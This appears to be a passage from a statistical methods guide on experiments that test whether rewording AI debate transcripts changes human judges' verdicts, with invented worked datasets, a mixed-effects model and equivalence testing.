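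Under the standards, researchers should also correct misconceptions. Half of the debaters in these transcripts argued for a wrong answer, and some judges will have believed them. In the debriefing, researchers should therefore give the correct answer to every debate and explain the repeats and edits. If judges withdraw their data after the debriefing, researchers should report how many did so in each reading sequence, since withdrawals, like other exclusions, can unbalance the groups.

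### A worked dataset

Suppose 250 judges each read ten debates twice, with four weeks between sessions. Each judge reads five of the debates in a different version each time and the other five in the same version both times. The debates come from a pool of 500 paired transcripts. Before the study, raters examine 100 randomly chosen pairs and find no change in meaning. At the end, judges recognize copies and paraphrases equally often.

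| Versions read | Pairs of readings | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original twice | 625 | 150 | 24.0% |
| Reworded version twice | 625 | 163 | 26.1% |
| One of each | 1,250 | 380 | 30.4% |

The average retest flip rate is 25.0%, so the excess flip rate is 5.4 points. If all the pairs of readings were independent, its standard error would be

√[0.304 × 0.696/1,250 + ¼ × (0.240 × 0.760/625 + 0.261 × 0.739/625)] = 0.018,

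or 1.8 points. The quarter appears because the calculation averages two retest rates. But each judge contributed ten pairs, and the plan allows for this clustering by multiplying the variance by 1.45. The standard error rises to 2.15 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 9.6 points.

The square root of the excess gives a typical shift of about 23 points, up or down, in a judge's choice probability, with an interval of 11 to 31 points.

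Some of the edits may still have changed the meaning. Even if a sample of 100 pairs contains no faulty edits, faulty edits elsewhere could have added up to 2.25 points to the excess. Subtracting 2.25 points from the estimate leaves 3.1 points, equivalent to a typical shift of 18 points, but subtracting it from the lower limit of 1.1 points leaves nothing. The experimenter can claim that judges flipped more often across versions than on retest, but she can't rule out that faulty edits caused all of the excess.

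The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes another way to make this comparison, the minimum-effect test. It tests whether an effect is larger than some uninteresting value, rather than zero. Here that value is 2.25 points. The estimate is 3.1 points above it, or 1.45 standard errors, which gives a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.07.

Resolving the doubt by collecting more verdicts would be expensive. If the flip rates stayed the same, it would take about 2,100 more pairs of readings to raise the lower limit above 2.25 points, at a cost of about $28,000 at the crowdworkers' price. Checking another 200 pairs of transcripts would cost much less. If raters who knew nothing about the verdicts found no faults in those either, the possible contribution of faulty edits would fall to about 0.75 points, and some of the excess would remain even at the lower limit. Both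 calculations assume that the raters miss no faults.

The net shift gives a firmer result. In first readings, the edited speaker won 588 of 1,250 verdicts (47%) on the original and 688 of 1,250 (55%) on the reworded version. This is a net shift of 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 12.7 after the same allowance for clustering. Faulty edits could account for about 1.5 points of the shift, which would still leave the edited speaker a gain of 1.8 points at the lower limit.

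The two results together give an estimate of how much the effect varies between cases. The 8-point net shift accounts for 0.64 points of the excess (0.08 squared). The other 4.7 points come from variation in the shifts, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the shifts followed a bell curve, the rewording would have hurt its speaker in more than a third of cases. That figure is uncertain, because at the lower limit of the excess, the standard deviation would be only about 7 points and the rewording would have hurt its speaker in about one case in eight.

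### A mixed-effects model of the same verdicts

The calculation above allows for clustering with a single multiplier, while a mixed-effects model describes the clustering directly. The model predicts each verdict from a few fixed effects, which apply to everyone, and from random effects, which vary between judges and debates. For the random effects, it mainly estimates how widely they vary.

For the log-odds that a judge chooses the edited speaker, a suitable model is

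log-odds = *a* + *J* + *T* + *C* + *γS* + *W*(*β* + *j* + *t* + *c*).

*W* is −½ for the original and +½ for the reworded version, so *β* is the average effect of the rewording. *S* is 0 at the first reading and 1 at the second, so *γ* covers practice and fatigue. The term *a* is a starting level. As in the simulation, *J* is the judge's general leaning, *T* is the transcript's lean and *C* is the judge's personal reaction to the debate. The small letters are the amounts by which the effect of the rewording differs from *β* for this judge, this transcript and this combination of the two.

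If verdicts agree less often across versions than on retest, the model captures the difference in *β*, *j*, *t* and *c*. If the extra flips in each direction cancel out, *β* would be near zero and *j*, *t* or *c* would vary widely.

The size of *β* is easy to misread. Adding a small amount *β* to the log-odds changes a choice probability *p* by about *β* × *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is half the retest flip rate. In the worked dataset, half the retest rate is 0.125, so a net shift of 8 points corresponds to a *β* of about

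0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64.

As in the simulation, the same addition moves undecided judges most. Here it moves a judge at 50% by 15 percentage points. The experimenter should therefore have the software predict every verdict under both wordings and report the average difference in percentage points.

The model uses every verdict and can estimate how much the effect varies between debates as well as between judges. It also requires more assumptions than the counts, including that the random effects follow bell curves. Two readings per judge and debate provide little information about *c*, so the software may fail or wrongly report that *c* doesn't vary. Carryover can bias the model because it uses second readings, and judges who repeat a remembered verdict will appear to have stronger leanings than they do. The report should present the counts first and use the model as a check. If the two disagree,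 the experimenter should find out why before trusting either.

### What confidence ratings add

A judge may choose the algal bloom with a confidence of 90 after reading the original and 55 after reading the reworded version. Her verdict is the same, but the edit may have made her less sure of it. In an easy debate, this could happen to nearly every judge without changing a single verdict.

To measure such movement, the experimenter combines the verdict and the confidence rating into one score. The rating is positive if the verdict is for the edited speaker and negative if it is against, so the score runs from −100 to 100. If the edited speaker argued for the bloom, this judge's score fell from 90 to 55. The average change in score is a more sensitive version of the net shift.

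Confidence also fluctuates when nothing has changed, so the experimenter needs the retest groups here too. The same subtraction works with the average squared change in score in place of the flip rate. Suppose that average is 2,000 across versions and 1,600 for the two retest groups. The difference of 400 is the average squared shift due to the rewording, so the typical shift is 20 points on the 200-point scale. As with flips, this assumes that judges don't repeat a remembered rating.

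A judge's confidence gives some indication of how firm and accurate a judgment is. Carro and colleagues found that judgments after a debate were more reliable when people were highly confident, and that people who began less confident gained more from the debate. But a debater whose reward depends on verdicts gains nothing when a judge becomes slightly surer without changing the verdict. If a phrasing shifts confidence but not verdicts, that is best treated as a reason to test it on closer debates.

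### What each result permits the experimenter to claim

The figures in this table are invented. "Retest" is the average flip rate of the two retest groups, and "control" is the net shift that the positive control produced.

| Pattern | Example | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| High flip rates everywhere | Retest 40%, across versions 41%, net shift 0 | Judges are inconsistent on these debates, so a single verdict is unreliable. The flips are not evidence that wording matters. |
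| Excess flips, no net shift | Retest 25%, across versions 31%, net shift 0 | The rewording changes verdicts in both directions, if faulty edits and memory can't explain the excess. Using the phrase everywhere gains a debater nothing on average. |
| Net shift, little excess | Retest 25%, across versions 26%, net shift 8 points | The phrase helps its speaker in debates like these. |
| No excess, failed positive control | Retest 25%, across versions 25%, control 0 | None about wording. The study failed to detect even a change of meaning. |
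| No excess, working positive control | Retest 25%, across versions 25%, control 15 points | Any effect is smaller than a stated margin, if an equivalence test supports this. |

The third pattern isn't a contradiction, because the excess flip rate squares small shifts.

In the last pattern, a working control shows that the study could detect a change in meaning as large as the control's. It doesn't show that the paraphrase had no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect a weaker effect. The experimenter needs an equivalence test to support a claim of no effect.

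She first chooses a margin, the largest net shift she would consider unimportant, and registers it before collecting data. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. If the margin is 5 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a shift of −5 or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out 5 or higher. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and 5.

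Suppose a study as large as the one in the worked dataset finds a net shift of 0.5 points. Its 90% interval runs from −3.5 to 4.5, so the experimenter can claim that the net shift is smaller than 5 points. The 95% interval runs from −4.2 to 5.2 and would not support that claim. The sample sizes in the last section used the stricter 95% rule, which requires about 2,100 judges per version. The 90% rule requires about 1,700. Either rule is defensible, but the experimenter has to choose one in advance.

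The same study could support only a much weaker conclusion about the excess flip rate. If judges flipped on 25.3% of cases across versions and 25.0% on retest, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the excess would be 3.7 points. That is above a registered limit of 2 points, so the result would be inconclusive. Shifts of about 19 points could still be common if they mostly canceled out.

A result can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* illustrates this with an invented study of whether carrying heavy boxes changes people's mood. The groups differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale, and the equivalence margin is 0.5 points in either direction. With 200 people per group, the 90% interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142, which excludes zero but stays within the margin.

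A debate study could find a net shift of 2 points with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 3.5. If the margin is 5 points, the experimenter should report that the phrasing has an effect and that the effect is smaller than the margin. Even a 2-point shift could matter if the verdicts serve as rewards.
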